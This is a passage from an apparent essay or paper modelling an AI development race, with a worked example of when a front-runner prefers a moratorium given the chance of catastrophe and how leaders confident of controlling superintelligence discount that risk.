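where *k* is the chance that racing to victory ends in catastrophe, *P* is the front-runner's chance of winning if neither races, and *P*ᵣ is its chance if it races alone.

Suppose *W* is 2 and racing would raise the chance of winning from 72% to 90%. If *k* is 10%, the leader prefers the moratorium only if *C* is at least 3, meaning that the leader considers a catastrophe at least twice as bad as losing. If *k* is 20%, the leader prefers the moratorium even if a catastrophe would be no worse than losing. A front-runner that would probably win anyway gains less by racing, so it needs less persuading.

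A leader's tenure would hardly affect this calculation, since a catastrophe soon after the breakthrough would probably kill the leader along with everyone else. But the danger deters only leaders who believe in it. A leader who is confident of controlling superintelligence will put *k* near zero, and may be just as confident that it would bring a decisive advantage.
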